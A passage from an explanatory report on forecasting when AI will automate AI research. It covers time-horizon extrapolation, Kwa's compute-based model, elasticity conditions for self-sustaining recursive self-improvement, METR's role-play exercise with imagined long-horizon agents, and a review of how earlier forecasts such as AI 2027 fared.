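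The bottom row also holds only if horizons in real work grow as fast as those on benchmarks. OpenAI's 80% figures suggest a doubling time of 18 months or more, at which 12.9 doublings would take at least 19 years. Its 50% figures suggest a doubling time of five months, at which the 2.2-hour horizon would reach a work year around the end of 2030. Seven months of data is too little to show which of these trends will last.

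Extrapolation is much more reliable over short periods. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended capability trends by six months to set an upper bound on the risk from further development, provided that the trend did not break. Over six months, horizons grow 3.2-fold at the faster pace and 1.8-fold at the slower one, so the two forecasts differ by less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of about 90 over four years.

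### If the doubling time itself changes

Let D be the length of the first doubling, and let each later doubling take r times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is then:

time left = D × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

With D at 3.6 months and a work year as the required horizon, the months left are:

| Starting horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
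| 40 hours | 16 | 20 | 26 |
| 16 minutes | 27 | 46 | 87 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the formula gives an infinite horizon after 36 months. The required horizon then matters much less, because the formula reaches any finite horizon within three years. If each doubling takes 10% more time than the one before, the time left depends heavily on how many doublings are still needed.

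The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a parameter of this kind. Thomas Kwa calculated that changing it could move the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that anyone has defined the time horizon well enough to estimate the parameter precisely.

The doubling time could shorten as AI helps more with research, but it could also lengthen. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributed part of the recent speed to companies rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing once it makes up a large share of the total. The post put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In November, the doubling time was still 3.6 months.

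### Models of what drives the trend

More complete models estimate the rate of progress from its causes, mainly computing power, researchers and the share of research that AI can do. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters and covers the automation first of coding and then of "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate.

Kwa built a simpler version with eight parameters in about 15 hours. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes it with two equations:

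rate of software improvement = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, or how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, C. L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does three quarters of all tasks, each remaining one gets four times as many people. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

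In the second equation, C × S is "effective compute", which combines computing power and software efficiency. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases beyond that point. The share of tasks AI can do approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Rough arithmetic shows why the estimate falls in the early 2030s. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. For that share to rise from the midpoint of his range to 99%, the odds that AI can do a given task must rise 165-fold, from 0.6 to 99. If 1 ÷ v is 2.85, the midpoint of his range, effective compute must grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about two million. He assumed that computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, the growth would take 5.7 years, until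 autumn 2031. The full model also allows for computing power growing more slowly after 2029, improvements getting harder and research getting faster, and its median falls in 2032.

Changing v from one end of Kwa's range to the other moves the date given by the same arithmetic from early 2029 to mid-2034. In the full model, v and β affect the date most. The relative importance of labor and computing power has little effect, because both grow quickly.

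Kwa chose some cautious assumptions, such as that AI never fully automates research and that doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That is a strong claim for a model whose inputs are educated guesses. He also thinks testing the model on earlier years is probably infeasible, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

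METR's later findings at Anthropic allow a partial check of Kwa's estimate. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. With the highest value of α in Kwa's range, AI would have to do nearly 80% of research tasks to have that effect. AI may have taken over tasks much faster than he assumed, which would make his date earlier. But labor could matter more than his range allows, or METR's estimate could be too high. The comparison is loose because METR measured scores on an index, not software efficiency.

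The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By November, the group had moved its forecasts earlier again and considered a Superhuman AI Researcher more likely than not in 2027. Kwa's model gives a later date partly because he made it in February, before most of this year's evidence was available.

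### When AI progress could sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks when AI's help with research would make acceleration self-sustaining, meaning that AI would improve faster and faster even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. The doubling at Anthropic doesn't establish that acceleration is self-sustaining, because the company was also adding staff and computing power.

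Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Acceleration is self-sustaining if:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

In symbols:

[ε(Ȧ,R) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))] × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Here ε(X,Y) is the elasticity of X with respect to Y. A is the efficiency of algorithms, Ȧ is how fast it improves, R is total research effort (people, AI and experiments combined), and C is now the capability of the models. The term ε(Ȧ,A) measures how past improvements affect the next ones. The return to research falls as it becomes harder to build on earlier work.

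Suppose the product is 0.6. A 10% improvement in algorithms produces better models, which do more research and add another 6%. That leads to a further 3.6%, and so on, with the total levelling off at about 25%. If the product is 1.2, the first 10% leads to 12%, then 14.4%, and the gains keep growing.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "recursive reproduction number", much like the one used for epidemics, to express a similar condition. It adds that the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid even if the number never passes 1.

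Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from published data. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year, which gives a return to research of 1. The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5, meaning that algorithms 2.7 times as efficient add about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition therefore holds if each extra point increases research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more than 15% more productive.

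The real figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when the benefit of AI to engineers was unclear. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Even if they are right, each point added only about 9% (4^(1/16) = 1.09), and the product is 0.56.

But the result depends on some very uncertain numbers. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has algorithms improving tenfold a year. Keeping everything else the same, the product becomes:

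| Uplift gained over the 16 points | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only one combination gives a product above 1, and it requires an uplift that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely exaggerated. The true product may be even lower, because people's labor is only part of research effort. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points have probably added more than the early ones.

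Even if the product is above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, but making it free cuts it by only 50%. Progress would speed up and then stall unless AI also learned to improve the other step. AI could also get much better at optimizing algorithms while improving more slowly at messier work, so the date it reaches each dangerous threshold might move by a different amount.

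A shortage of computing power for experiments is another possible limit. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily extra labor can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

In a METR note with the same title as the economics paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) say that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. METR also saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in that conclusion.

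### Two hours with imaginary AIs

METR tried a much quicker way to look for bottlenecks. Kwa (2026) describes a two-hour exercise in which a manager and two researchers pretended to have AIs with a 200-hour horizon, about 17 times that of the best models at the time. They kept their real priorities, and everyone else in the imagined world had only the technology of February 2026.

Each 15-minute turn represented half a working day, and the players got through two days of imagined work. They filled in a spreadsheet with what they and their agents would do each hour. The agents succeeded half the time on well-defined 200-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 40-hour ones. Kwa, the gamemaster, decided how well the agents did on work that was harder to check.

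Most people thought they had worked three to five times as fast as they would have with the real models of February. If a 17-fold longer horizon makes people three times as fast, speed rises roughly with the horizon to the power 0.39. Lengthening the horizon from 40 hours to 2,000 would then speed them up by a further factor of only 4.6. If the speed-up in the exercise was fivefold, the same calculation gives a factor of about nine.

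The agents carried out ideas almost as soon as the players had them, so the players spent their time understanding results, checking work and deciding what to do next. Kwa sketched a future METR project that takes 42 days but needs only about eight hours of work from agents. The schedule includes ten days waiting for access to an unreleased model, five days running tests and two weeks waiting for an AI company to review the findings. Making the agents' work instantaneous would shorten the project by less than 1%.

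People would adapt, for example by running several projects at once or starting long experiments before they knew whether they needed them. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, suggested having agents predict a reviewer's comments or the results of a survey. Researchers could then improve a draft several times before sending it out.

The speed-up is only a guess, and METR's 2025 trial showed how badly people can misjudge AI speed-ups. The players also do an unusual kind of research. An AI company doesn't have to wait for access to its own models, but it does have to wait for training runs. Kwa proposed a version of the game for AI research, which would be more useful for timelines. METR may be able to test its guesses soon, since models will reach a 200-hour horizon around the summer of 2027 if their horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

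### The case for later dates

A possible slowdown in the growth of computing power is the most concrete reason to expect slower progress. In Kwa's model, this growth accounts for about 37% of the growth in effective compute. If computing power stopped growing and horizons tracked effective compute, a horizon doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to about 5.7 months. The real effect could be larger, because researchers would also have less computing power for experiments, and some algorithmic improvements work only in larger training runs.

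Companies may struggle to keep adding computing power because they lack electricity or money. Public opposition is also an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data center projects that developers canceled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance.

If spending caused much of the recent acceleration, the acceleration may end when spending growth slows. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that training compute wasn't the cause, but spending still could be, since companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

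Ord, writing for Forethought, argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people is itself a reason for a wide distribution. A forecaster whose range covers only a few years must believe that almost everyone with another view is mistaken, although many of them are equally capable and know about different fields. A survey asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined 80% interval of their answers ran from years to centuries. Their forecasts also became about 30% shorter between 2022 and 2023.

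The argument is stronger as a case against confidence in a particular year than as a case for a late arrival. Ord himself warns against ignoring the chance of an early arrival, which he compares to a mayor ignoring a 20% risk that the local volcano will erupt next year. Expert disagreement should also count for less when some experts have seen evidence that others haven't, such as the parts of METR's report that Anthropic removed.

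### How earlier forecasts have done

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overestimated how quickly AI would become able to complete long tasks. According to Naam, its chart showed AI completing, by about now, software tasks that take people months. METR finds a horizon of about a work week, even at 50% success. If "months" means two months, the forecast was too high by a factor of eight, or about 11 months of progress at the recent pace. Naam puts the error at more than a hundredfold when the forecast is compared with real work at OpenAI and Google. Ord notes, however, that by the time the group wrote the scenario, it regarded 2027 as an illustrative early date.

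The same scenario predicted the speed-up in research too late. thezvi reports that the twofold speed-up at Anthropic came several months earlier than the scenario had it. The group had lengthened its timelines in December 2025, largely because it had come to expect less of a research speed-up from AI before coding was fully automated. Within a year, METR's evidence suggested a larger speed-up than the group expected.

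Greenblatt's forecast of a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for 2026 also looks too low compared with the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI implied by METR's central figures. But the gap nearly disappears with Ord's correction for Claude Mythos's large training run. If the overall speed-up was only 1.4-fold, and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is 1.32-fold, just above Greenblatt's range.

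Forecasters were cautious too. In an August 2025 pilot study by METR, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave it 8%. METR's range for Anthropic already extends to threefold, but it covers only one company and uses a different measure, so it does not resolve the forecast, although 8% now looks low.

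Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. By Naam's rule of thumb, the newest models can complete tasks of about nine hours on METR's scale with that reliability. That length would have to double 4.2 times to reach a work month, which at the recent pace would happen around February 2028. The benchmark trend would therefore reach month-long tasks only slightly after the start of 2028, though they remain far off in the data from real work.

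In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said a similar milestone would almost certainly be reached by 2030. The year 2026 is nearly over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, acknowledged that AI couldn't yet design and develop its own successor without people.
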